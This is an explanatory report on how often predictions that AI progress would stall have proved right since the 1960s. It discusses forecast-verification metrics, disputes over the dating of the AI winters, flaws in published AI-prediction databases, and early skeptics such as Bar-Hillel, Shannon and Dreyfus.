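# How often predictions of AI stagnation have been right, from the 1960s to 2026

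## What it means to count correct stall predictions

Artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make machines do what otherwise takes human thought, became a named field of research in the mid-1950s. Since the 1960s, outside critics and sometimes the field's own researchers have predicted that it would stop advancing, slow down or run out of money. By the usual account, something like this happened twice, in periods known in the field as AI winters. Anyone who now predicts another winter, or dismisses such a prediction, has reason to ask how earlier predictions turned out, even if the answer cannot settle what comes next. AI as Normal Technology's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* acknowledges that researchers in deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on data) have proved skeptics wrong before, but denies that the past predicts the future.

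There is no agreed figure for the share of stall predictions that came true. No published tally appears to cover the whole period, and people could still dispute one, because the result would depend on which statements were included, what counted as a stall, and how long the counter waited for one. Scoring rules change the result even when the record is tidy. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own one-year forecasts about AI, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its forecasts from 2018 to 2025. Its score is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits get half credit.

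### Stall calls and what people confuse with them

A stall call is a public statement, made on a known date, that AI or a named approach to it has stopped or will stop advancing, will slow markedly, or will lose its funding. Many calls don't say when the stall will happen, and a call that gives no date by which it could prove wrong is an open-ended call. The definition includes named approaches because a critic may be right that one technique has stopped advancing while the field progresses with another.

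A prediction that human-level AI is far off does not count as a prediction that progress will stall. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. About 42% of them thought that machines with adult human intelligence were more than 50 years away, but they could still have expected steady progress throughout that time. Predictions of when human-level AI will arrive are also much easier to find than predictions of stalls. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the research project AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions of this kind by 2018.

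Claims that present systems have a flaw are harder to distinguish from stall predictions, because the same people tend to make both. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, observes that deep-learning systems are brittle and make unpredictable errors when a situation differs from their training data. This claim is about the systems of 2021, and it could be entirely correct even if the systems of 2023 were far better. But she also writes that "the AI cycle of springs and winters is likely to continue", which is a stall prediction and has to be graded separately. It is open-ended, since she names no year by which the next winter must arrive.

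A claim that AI is overvalued counts as a stall prediction only if its author adds that investors will withdraw their money or that progress will stop. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) defines an "AI bubble" as an unsustainable level of public interest in AI that exceeds its capabilities. This definition compares interest with what AI can do now, and investors can overpay for a technology that keeps improving.

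### Hits, false alarms and two different rates

Weather forecasters have long had to judge predictions of rare events, and their bookkeeping suits stall calls fairly well. NOAA's *Forecast Verification Glossary*, from the American weather and oceans agency, sorts forecasts and events into four boxes. With stalls in place of storms, the table looks like this:

| | A stall occurred | No stall occurred |
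|---|---|---|
| Someone predicted a stall | Hit | False alarm |
| No one predicted a stall | Miss | Correct rejection |

A hit is a stall call whose predicted stall came in time, under a stated test of what a stall is. A false alarm is a stall call whose time ran out without one. Two rates follow:

hit rate = hits / (hits + false alarms)

detection rate = stalls that someone predicted / all stalls

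The hit rate is the share of predictions that came true, among those whose deadline has passed. The detection rate is the share of actual stalls that someone predicted. In the weather table, both rates have the same numerator because there is one forecast for each place and period. With stall predictions the numerators can differ, because ten correct predictions of the same stall count as ten hits but only one detected stall.

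The two rates can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a field stalls four times in sixty years. Its critics predict a stall 40 times. Six of those predictions come true, and together they cover all four stalls, so the critics' hit rate is 6/40, or 15%, and their detection rate is 100%. A more cautious observer makes only two predictions in that time, both correct and both about the same stall, so her hit rate is 100% but her detection rate is 1/4, or 25%. Whether the critics or the observer were "right more often" depends on which rate is meant.

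*Wall Street indexes predicted nine out of the last five recessions*, by Popik, takes its title from a joke Paul Samuelson used in his *Newsweek* column in September 1966. Read literally, the joke means that the stock market predicted every recession, a detection rate of 100%, but that only five of its nine predictions were right, a hit rate of 56%. Professional forecasters make the opposite error and predict too few recessions. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared the average private forecast for 63 countries with outcomes between 1992 and 2014, a period with 153 recession years. In April of the year before, forecasters predicted 13 recessions, of which 5 occurred, so their hit rate was 38% and their detection rate 3%. By October of the recession year itself, they had 118 hits, 33 false alarms and 35 misses, which puts both rates just under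 80%. Much of that improvement came from waiting until the recession was nearly over, so a prediction's lead time affects how much credit it deserves.

A detection rate on its own is easy to inflate. The Developmental Testbed Center's *Traditional Verification Methods*, a guide to scoring weather forecasts, warns that forecasters can improve it artificially by predicting the event more often. A critic who predicted an AI winter every year would have a perfect detection rate. The guide also calls the detection rate the "hit rate", but this report uses "hit rate" for what NOAA's glossary calls the "success ratio". Readers comparing figures across fields need to check which fraction each author means.

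Neither formula uses the correct rejections, the occasions on which nobody predicted a stall and none came. Counting them can make forecasts of rare events look better than they are. In 1884, Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, gives his results: 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct rejections. Finley could claim that 96.6% of his forecasts were correct, but a critic replied that always forecasting "no tornado" would have scored 98.2%. Both scores are high because tornadoes were rare. Finley's hit rate of 28% and detection rate of 55% are much better measures of his skill. Correct rejections are also hard to count for AI, since few people publish a statement each year saying they expect no winter.

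A hit rate of 28% may be good or bad, depending on how common the event is. It should be compared with the chance rate, which is the hit rate a forecaster would get by predicting stalls in randomly chosen years. NOAA calculates the hits due to chance by multiplying the number of event forecasts by the frequency of the event, so the chance rate equals that frequency. Tornadoes struck on 51 of Finley's 2,803 occasions, or 1.8%, so his 28% was far better than chance. Recessions occurred in 12% of the country-years that An and colleagues studied, so the economists' 38% looks respectable, though it rests on 13 forecasts. If a third of all years since 1960 had been followed by a stall soon enough to count as a hit, a critic of AI would need a hit rate well above a third to show any skill.

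### What would count as a stall, and by when

The resolution horizon is the number of years after a prediction within which the stall must come for the prediction to count as correct. Suppose someone had predicted in 1980 that the money for AI would dry up, without saying when. The prediction would be a false alarm with a five-year horizon, since 1985 fell in the middle of a boom, but correct with a ten-year horizon. When a prediction gives no date, the person counting has to choose the horizon. If they don't set one, the prediction can never be counted as wrong, only as correct or still pending.

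An outcome criterion is a measure for deciding whether AI has stalled, and four are in common use. Under a capability criterion, AI stalls when its systems stop improving, or improve much more slowly, at the tasks people want them to do. Under a funding criterion, it stalls when governments and companies cut research funding. Under a market criterion, it stalls when AI companies lose value or their product sales fall. The loosest criterion is a decline in public mood, judged by signs such as fewer written mentions of AI and lower attendance at AI conferences.

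An AI winter ordinarily means a period of reduced funding and interest, which is how Wikipedia's *AI winter* describes it, and the definition doesn't include capability. Someone who predicts that the technology will hit a limit and someone who predicts that grants will stop can therefore both cite the same winter as evidence that they were right, even though only one of them may have been.

### The winters in brief

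The field's founders made ambitious predictions. Herbert Simon, one of the best known, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Muehlhauser points out that Simon, read in context, also expected people to keep an economic advantage in many kinds of job. Still, the period's tone was confident, and American military agencies paid for most of the work.

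Funding for AI then fell, at different times in different places. In 1966 an official American committee reported that machine translation of general scientific text did not exist and was not in immediate prospect, and funding for translation projects ended. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical proof of what the simplest neural networks cannot do, and support for neural networks then dwindled too. The best-known setback came in 1973, when the mathematician James Lighthill delivered a scathing review of AI to Britain's Science Research Council. The British government then ended its support for AI research in all but two universities. At about the same time, Congress required DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to confine itself to work with a direct military use. *A brief history of AI* (2021) gives the standard account, which treats these cuts as the first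 AI winter.

The field recovered with expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. One of them configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Japan announced a ten-year plan for intelligent computers in 1981, and fear of Japan led the American and British governments to spend more on AI. According to the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which Muehlhauser quotes, the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

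The AI boom of the 1980s did not last. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh explains that companies bought software to automate expertise, then found that they had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 Digital Equipment employed 59 technical staff for this maintenance. DARPA had given up its flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle, at the end of 1987. Researchers had already used the phrase "AI winter" in a warning at a 1984 conference panel. Mitchell, who finished her doctorate in 1990, recalls being advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

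Neural networks, which had remained a minor research area, revived the field. Large datasets from the web and fast parallel chips let researchers train networks with many layers, and deep learning came to dominate tasks including speech recognition, translation and image recognition. Wikipedia dates the sharp rise in interest and investment from about 2012.

### Historians disagree about the dates

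The usual dates for the two winters are 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. They look firmer than they are, especially the first pair.

Muehlhauser read several histories of the field and found that they disagree about when the first AI winter happened. Some authors start it around 1973, with the Lighthill report and the DARPA cuts. Russell and Norvig give the years 1966–1973 the heading "A dose of reality", which places the disappointment almost entirely before that winter. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a long history of the subject, concedes in *Boomtimes* (2013) that the events of the 1970s caused difficulties for basic research, but holds that the promise of applications sustained overall funding. He calls roughly 1975–1985 "boomtimes", a period that includes most of the supposed first winter.

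Haigh goes further in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, arguing that historians have relied too much on a few elite laboratories, where the DARPA cuts hurt most and whose alumni wrote the memoirs. He found that membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 in 1973, the year of Lighthill's report, to 3,500 by mid-1978. This growth makes it hard to say that the field as a whole shrank. But membership measures interest and is weak evidence about grants or results, so the figures do not rule out a "winter" in the sense that the leading laboratories lost money. Part of the disagreement over the 1970s is therefore about which outcome to measure. Russell and Norvig's heading refers to disappointed hopes, Lighthill's report to British funding, and Haigh's count to the number of people interested in AI.

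Historians agree more widely that a winter began in the late 1980s, but not on when it ended or how far it reached. Haigh describes a two-decade slump, and notes that by 2010 books mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the peak, with the rate still falling. Yet in South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that combined attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak to a low around 1999. During those same years, however, statistical methods made dictation software usable on home computers, and in 1996 a neural network from Bell Labs went into commercial machines for reading cheques. Much of this work went by other names, such as pattern recognition or machine learning. A 1986 prediction that enthusiasm for AI was about to collapse therefore counts as correct,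 but a prediction that machines were about to stop getting better at such tasks is correct only if we exclude work no longer called AI.

These disagreements affect both rates. A 1972 prediction that AI funding would collapse within five years would be correct by the usual dates but a false alarm by Nilsson's account of overall funding. Sources also disagree about how many stalls there were to detect. Haigh would count one, the usual chronology has two, and Wikipedia adds at least five smaller episodes, starting with the failure of machine translation in 1966. Several of these smaller episodes overlap with one another or with the first winter.

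## Collections of AI predictions and why they contain few stall calls

Calculating how often stall calls were right requires a list of them. Researchers have compiled several lists of AI predictions, some of them long, but mostly to learn when people thought machines would match human intelligence. A 1985 prediction that funding for expert systems would soon run out doesn't answer that question, so researchers compiling such a list would have had no reason to include it.

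### How Armstrong and Sotala built their database

The best-known list is the one used in Armstrong and Sotala's *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for predictions about AI and found 257, the earliest from the 1950s. According to Armstrong's *AI timeline prediction data*, the work was commissioned and paid for by the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

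Armstrong and Sotala divide AI predictions into four types. A timeline or outcome prediction gives the date of a milestone. A scenario is conditional, such as the claim that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were cheap to run and easy to copy. A plan is a claim that a particular project would succeed if someone tried it. The fourth type, "issues and metastatements", covers claims about the whole field and about problems with an approach, including arguments that AI is impossible. Most stall calls would belong to this fourth type, but Armstrong and Sotala analysed only the timeline predictions, 95 of the 257, and left the other types for later papers. Some of the remaining 162 may be stall calls, though nobody seems to have published a count.

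Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 predictions to the single year in which its author expected human-level AI. For a range, Armstrong used the midpoint. For a year given with a 50% likelihood, he used that year, and for a source that reported several experts, he used the median expert's date. Some people had dated only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, and he left their dates unchanged because there were about as many of one as of the other. When the wording was vague, he read extracts from the papers to judge what it meant. For example, a 1980 prediction of AI "within thirty years" becomes 1995 if the phrase describes a range and 2010 if it describes a deadline.

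These rules don't capture predictions of a stall. Someone who expects AI research to stop for ten years and then resume may give the same arrival date as someone who expects slow, steady progress, and the spreadsheet will record them identically. Someone who thinks human-level AI will never come gives no date to extract. The closest thing to pessimism in the data is a few very late dates, seven of them after 2100.

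Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nobody could tell expert predictions of AI from non-expert ones, or from past failures. They counted 62 of the 95 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) put AI between 16 and 25 years after the prediction, and so did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Experts also often disagreed with one another by fifty years.

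Each of the 15 failures shows only that human-level AI took longer than one person expected. That could happen while the field advanced every year, so skeptics can't count a missed arrival date as a correct stall call.

### The misread column

The comparison of experts with non-experts was invalid because it rested on a misreading of the spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data did not sort people by expertise. One column recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, with entries such as "causal model", "outside view", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". "Expert authority" apparently meant that an expert had relied on intuition without giving reasons, or that a non-expert had relied on experts. It appears for 62 predictions and not for the other 33, which are exactly the paper's numbers of experts and non-experts.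 Armstrong and Sotala both accepted that there had been a mistake.

This put AI researchers who explained their reasoning among the non-experts. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of general AI, was classed as a non-expert, while the journalist Brad Darrach was classed as an expert. Five people, including I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups because they had given reasons on one occasion and not on another. Grace found only about ten entries that were obviously misclassified, but she thought another 30 or so were doubtful for other reasons, and judged the result too unreliable to show much about experts.

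Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the predictors' occupations. His "AGI researchers" group consists of people working explicitly towards artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities.

| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI after more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
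| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data are very sparse, as Armstrong said. Still, the groups now look quite different, and people outside the field are the most pessimistic. MIRI added a warning to the paper in October 2017, almost five years after it came out.

The correction changed the meaning of one column but none of the statements, and Grace could discover the error only because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data. A tally of stall calls would be open to the same kind of mistake. It could, for example, have one column for whether the speaker was a skeptic and another for whether the speaker had predicted a stall. Anyone who confused the two would count every complaint about brittle software as a failed prediction of collapse, which would wrongly lower the hit rate. The only real protection is to print the original words next to the code assigned to them.

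The paper's argument from past failures also suffers from selection bias, as AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. Failed predictions are a biased sample because short-range ones have had more chances to fail. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years, and that it had not arrived by the end of 2010. All three of the 1980 predictions would have failed, along with two from 1990 and one from 2000. Half of these failures are ten-year predictions, though only a third of all the predictions were. Armstrong and Sotala nevertheless found that failed predictions resemble the whole collection. For that to happen, later predictors must have chosen different time horizons from earlier ones, so the resemblance is no reason to assume that recent predictions share the old faults.

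The same bias affects stall calls. A call made in 2022 with a three-year deadline has already resolved as a hit or a miss, while one made that year with a ten-year deadline can so far count only as a hit or as pending. A fair count has to leave out each call until its deadline has passed. Otherwise it will include early hits from long-deadline calls before any of those calls can count as misses.

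### Whose predictions end up in a collection

AI Impacts later reduced the database from 95 entries to 65, according to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* page. The editors removed duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, statements that were not about general AI, and some data they thought had been gathered in a biased way. They also dropped repeat predictions that the same person had made within ten years, and added a few predictions that the original search had missed.

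They replaced Armstrong's single year with two: the latest year at which a speaker implies that human-level AI is still unlikely, and the earliest year at which the speaker implies that it is likely. Skeptical predictions such as "AI will not be here by 2080" can now be recorded, but as statements about when AI will arrive, not about a stall.

Muehlhauser's study looked at who had made the 65 forecasts. Five came from the earliest AI scientists and 18 from a close circle of futurists who met on internet mailing lists in the 1990s. Another 23 came from interviews that one man, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together that is 46 of 65, or 71%. (Muehlhauser puts 29 more under "other", which would bring the total to 75. The sum works with 19, so the figure may be a slip.)

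The people who built the collection had ties to some of those whose predictions it contains. MIRI had created LessWrong, the discussion site that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of the 1990s futurists had co-founded MIRI. Muehlhauser suspected that searchers with different acquaintances, for example in machine learning, might have found a fairly different set. He found several more forecasts just by reading histories of the field. He also noted that much of the data came from secondary sources, which he had often found to disagree with the originals on this subject.

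The collection's worst gap for studying stalls is from 1971 to 1992. The search found only three forecasts made in that period, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated the growth of computing power. By the usual chronology, those years include all of the first AI winter and most of the second, and a 1984 conference panel warned of an "AI winter". The collection can't be used to calculate how often people saw stalls coming, because the gap shows only that few people published a date for human-level AI, and others may have made different kinds of predictions.

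Skeptics may also have written less. Muehlhauser observed that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about the expected pace of progress towards human-level machines. He thought it possible that most early AI scientists doubted progress would be rapid but had less motive than the optimists to say so in writing, though he had little direct evidence for this. In the time he spent looking, the only clearly skeptical AI scientist he found from the early period was Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory.

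Some skeptics expressed doubts about AI without making a forecast that a collection could record. In a 1961 panel discussion that Muehlhauser quotes, Marvin Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day, the IBM 704, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. Pierce plainly doubted the optimists, but he said of the future, "I do not know what is going to happen". Longer critiques could be just as hard to code as forecasts. Muehlhauser considers the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI largely correct, but it addresses the weakness of the methods of the 1960s rather than when AI would arrive.

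Published statements also differ from what people say when someone asks them. AI Impacts compared several surveys with statements by similar kinds of people and found that the surveys tended to give later dates, by about a decade. For example, the AI researchers whom Kruel interviewed gave a median date of 2062, compared with 2051 for AI researchers in the collection. AGI researchers were an exception and gave slightly earlier dates in surveys. AI Impacts suggests that people volunteer their more surprising views. If so, a collection of published stall calls probably has too many confident predictions of collapse and too few mild doubts. That would tend to lower the hit rate, since predictions of a collapse are less likely to be right than predictions of a slowdown.

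### What the 1972 poll adds

The 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists is the oldest known survey on human-level AI, and it gives some idea of what a collection of quotations misses. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, printed the answers only as a graph, but *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, by Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, has a table from the same year of what appears to be the same data. In Muehlhauser's reading of the table, 27% of respondents expected a machine with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected one in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it was further off.

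The poll answers were far less optimistic than the predictions published at the time. In the cleaned database, all six predictions from before 1980 put human-level AI less than 30 years away, while the median answer in the poll was 50 years. AI Impacts calculated a less than 2% chance that six predictions drawn at random from the whole collection would all be under 30 years.

Armstrong and Sotala's original database apparently recorded the entire poll as one prediction, which would fit Armstrong's rule of reducing a group of experts to its median member. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counted 63 respondents to the poll and only eleven other predictions from before 1980. (A twelfth, credited to Firschein and Coles, seems to be an accidental duplicate of the poll.) The poll makes up 8% of the early record if it counts as a single entry alongside the other eleven, and 85% (63 of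 74) if each respondent counts separately. The common belief that early AI researchers all expected success within a generation depends a good deal on which count one uses.

It is unclear how well the poll represents the field, because Michie does not explain how the 67 respondents were chosen or how many people declined to answer. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* page, it is also unclear whether he ran the poll himself. The "median of 50 years" is less precise than it sounds, because respondents seem to have had only five possible answers, with none between 20 and 50 years, so someone who thought 35 may have ticked 50.

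The poll also did not measure expectations of a stall. Michie reports answers about industrial spin-offs, exchanges with brain research, and whether intelligent machines might take over human affairs, but he describes no questions about funding or a slowdown. This is a real loss because he was writing while the Lighthill report, the first item in his list of references, was still awaiting publication. Michie himself wrote that the new subject was "here to stay". Some of his British respondents may have been much less sure about their grants, but nobody seems to have recorded their views.

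Later surveys also mainly asked people when they expected human-level or general AI. *Forecasting AI Progress* counted 19 such surveys, beginning with the one from 1972.

### Newer lists

Since 2023, the LessWrong writer jessicata has published a yearly list of AI predictions and graded those from earlier lists whose dates have passed. These lists are broader than the older databases, covering claims about test scores, data centres, robots and jobs as well as arrival dates, so they could easily include stall calls. She describes the 2025 list as a convenience sample and says she preferred specific, near-term predictions because they are quicker to grade.

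Of the 11 graded predictions in the 2025 edition, one was correct, one was partly correct, and nine were false, mostly false or likely false. Most of the failures came from people who expected too much. One forecaster, for instance, gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2025. The compiler warns of a selection effect, since people who expect impressive results are more likely to make notable short-term predictions about AI.

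Only two of the 11 predictions are clearly skeptical. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of deep learning, predicted that no single system would manage more than four of a list of hard tasks by the end of 2025, and the compiler marked him correct. The compiler's own skeptical guess, from 2023, failed. She expected language models to keep failing at a certain word puzzle, or at least at something similar that people find easy, and she concluded that she had underestimated them. Neither prediction is a stall call, because each set a level that AI would not reach by a certain date, and AI could improve a great deal without reaching it.

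The list also has 74 predictions that were still open when it came out. On a generous reading, about 15 of them are skeptical, meaning the speaker expects something not to happen, or to happen later than enthusiasts think. For instance, the AI researcher Andrew Ng thinks general AI is at least decades away, and Marcus expects household robots to remain mostly demonstrations through 2026. But only one is plainly a stall call. François Chollet, who designs tests of machine reasoning, suggested that the AI bubble would burst in 2026. His prediction is about markets, and its deadline is the end of 2026.

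Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, made a borderline prediction that large language models would no longer be at the leading edge of AI within about a decade. This would be a stall call about a named approach if the models fell behind because they stopped improving, but they could also keep improving and be overtaken by something better. Even counting Sutton's prediction, only 2 of the 85 entries are stall calls, and neither has resolved.

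Readers of the 2025 list disagreed about some of the grades. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The compiler marked this false "in the relevant sense", arguing that a raw count of lines is not a useful measure. One commenter replied that counting lines was a fairly natural reading of Amodei's claim, though he too thought the prediction was probably wrong. A prediction such as "progress will slow markedly", which has no number or deadline, leaves even more room for disagreement.

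### The missing tally

There appears to be no published tally of stall calls, though somebody may have made a small count in a thesis or blog post under another name. The existing collections can't be used to calculate a hit rate because they contain no resolved stall calls. Armstrong and Sotala's 95 entries and AI Impacts' 65 are all about when AI will arrive, and the one or two stall calls in the 2025 list are still open.

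Anyone who wants to know how often predictions of stagnation have been right has to gather the predictions anew, and how they search will affect the result. Histories of the AI winters tend to quote the people who warned of them, so starting there will turn up too many correct predictions. Articles that mock failed predictions will turn up too many wrong ones. To avoid this, a commenter on the LessWrong list proposed a program that would collect every prediction made by the hundred or so most prominent AI commentators over the past couple of years, grade them, and report how often each person erred by predicting progress that was too fast or too slow. The program would not depend on which predictions people happened to remember, but it would need them all to be online, which is a reasonable assumption for 2025 but not for 1972.

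## Stall predictions from 1960 to the early 2000s

About a dozen individuals and committees made the stall predictions from this period that people still quote. Most of these predictions concern one method or one application, and hardly any give a date. It is also hard to tell whether some of them predicted what followed or helped cause it, because the people who made them were advising the agencies that paid for the research.

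### Machine translation, 1953 to 1963

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher at the Hebrew University, believed that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his working time on machine translation. In 1953 he wrote that fully automatic, high-accuracy translation seemed out of the question in the near future (Bar-Hillel, 1953). By the end of 1958, he estimated, the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and was spending about $3 million a year. After visiting almost all the main American research centres, he wrote in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether".

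Bar-Hillel thought researchers felt close to a working system because they had quickly solved many problems, but had solved only the easy ones. The sentences "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana", credited to Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, illustrate a hard one. To parse both correctly, a program has to know that fruit flies exist and time flies don't. Bar-Hillel offered to find printed Russian sentences that any program then available would fail to translate properly. He set out what he considered an almost complete proof in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. He used "high quality" to mean the standard of an average qualified translator.

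In the same survey, Bar-Hillel thought that commercial centres where people corrected machine drafts had a serious chance of becoming a reality soon. His stall prediction therefore concerns only one goal within one application, and he gave no time limit other than "never".

Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary in 1954, similarly wrote in 1963 that the outlook was "grim" for anyone still hoping for high-quality, fully automatic translation (quoted in Dreyfus, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, 1965). His laboratory dropped its work on Russian and turned to English syntax. He also expected that machines for reading print would handle only very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript, in the foreseeable future.

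By the end of the decade most of the field agreed with Bar-Hillel. Josselson (1971) reported general agreement that fully automatic, high-quality translation was exceedingly difficult, if not impossible. Progress later came from statistical techniques that relied on large amounts of text instead of hand-written rules. IBM had developed these techniques for speech recognition and applied them to translation in the late 1980s. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) wrote in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that computers translated most passages at least understandably. This still fell short of Bar-Hillel's standard, but was much closer to it than he had thought possible.

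### Taube and Shannon

In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube published one of the first book-length attacks on AI. According to Muehlhauser, Taube argued that machine intelligence is incompatible with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Muehlhauser objects that the brain is intelligent without violating the theorem, so a machine might be too. Taube also argued that translation needs intuition, which he said computers lack. He seemed to argue that machine learning was impossible, while admitting that some programs already learned to play games. Muehlhauser found these arguments so unpersuasive that he stopped reading after four chapters.

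Taube's claim covers the whole field and has no date. It also may not count as a stall prediction, because someone can believe that machines will never truly think and still expect them to become more useful every year. In the same year, the philosopher J. R. Lucas made an argument based on Gödel's theorem, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that it sets no limit on what machines can do, so there is nothing to test.

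Claude Shannon's forecast is much easier to test because it is the only early one with a horizon in years. In 1963 he wrote that simulating the brain's nerve cells was an important line of research with a long-range future, but that, barring a genuine breakthrough in neurophysiology, he did not expect much "in the way of spectacular results within the next decade or two". He predicted slow progress only for this approach. In the same article he expected remarkable advances over the same period in heuristic programming, which uses rules of thumb to limit a search. The forecast period ended between 1973 and 1983, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that showed how to train networks with several layers in 1986.

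### What Dreyfus said had stalled

Hubert Dreyfus came to AI through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Hubert as a philosophical consultant to evaluate its AI programme, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon led. He gave a talk there in August 1964, and RAND published it as a paper in December 1965 with a note that the views were his own. "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" compares AI researchers to alchemists, who extracted mercury from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold.

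A long section headed "Signs of stagnation" covers four areas of research. In each, Dreyfus found early success followed by unexpected difficulty, although pattern recognition had fewer early successes than the others.

Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The program he wrote with Newell and J. C. Shaw lost its last official game to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. Dreyfus thought that machines still played badly, and that their only improvement in nine years was moving from a six-by-six board to a full one.

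In problem solving, a 1957 program by the same three men had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard logic text, and a successor solved simple puzzles. But in 1962 Newell conceded that most of the problems of organising such programs were still at least partly unsolved, and Dreyfus knew of no progress since then.

Translation had the earliest success and, in his view, the clearest failure. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on it over ten years and learned mainly that language was more complex than anyone had suspected.

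In pattern recognition, programs could transcribe hand-sent Morse code and learn to read hand-printed letters, but a programmer usually had to specify which features to look for. Dreyfus acknowledged one program that generated its own features, but considered its method rigid and brute-force.

All these claims were about the recent past, so a reader in 1965 could check them. To argue that the trouble would last, Dreyfus described three things that he thought people could do and digital computers could not.

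Dreyfus called the first of these "fringe consciousness". A chess player notices an opponent's undefended rook and only then starts to calculate moves. The evidence of the time suggested that players consider fewer than 100 positions before a move, so Dreyfus inferred that a vague awareness of the whole board draws their attention to the rook, rather than a check of every possibility. A computer has no such awareness and must consider each fact explicitly or leave it out. In Dreyfus's example of betting on horses, a bettor usually looks at a horse's age, jockey and past results, but occasionally the result depends on whether the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program that checks every such fact will never finish, and one that ignores them will sometimes lose to an intelligent person.

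The second was the ability to tell the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones. Programmers could build this distinction into a program, but a program that had to discover it would need a second program to plan its search, the second would need a third, and so on without end.

The third was tolerance of ambiguity. A word's meaning depends on the words around it, whose meanings also depend on context. People settle each meaning only as far as they need to. A machine that needs every meaning fixed before it can fix any of them gets stuck in a loop.

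### What Dreyfus expected next

From this analysis Dreyfus derived a separate forecast for each of four kinds of activity.

| Kind of activity | Some of his examples | What he expected of digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Suitable for programming |
| Non-formal | Riddles, translating natural language, recognising distorted patterns | No success |
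| Simple formal | Checkers, noughts and crosses, reading a typed page | Further progress |
| Complex formal | Chess, go, recognising complex patterns in noise | Success only to a small extent |

He therefore expected some AI research to continue, including useful work on simple formal problems. He also thought a chess player who picked out the promising area of the board and let a machine calculate from there would be a formidable opponent. But he wrote that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run such machines would have to be non-digital.

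He gave no deadline, and he was more certain in some places than in others that the limit was close. At the end of the second part he wrote that the slowdown and the failed predictions "suggest the boundary may be near". He added that only experiments could show how far faster machines and better programs might push it back. Twenty pages later he wrote that "the boundary is near".

Simon's ten-year deadline passed in 1967 without a computer chess champion. Digital computers later passed several of the limits listed in the table. In 2011, IBM's Watson defeated the human champions of *Jeopardy!*, a television quiz full of ambiguous clues, and by 2014 computers could beat any human at chess.

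### How later readers judged him

Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's work "very prescient". They credit him with predicting that the optimism of 1965 would fade and that decent chess programs were still a long way off. They also think he understood why, because he saw how much computers would struggle with ambiguity and context. They are more impressed because he had no background in AI, and they think people in 1965 had good reason to find him implausible.

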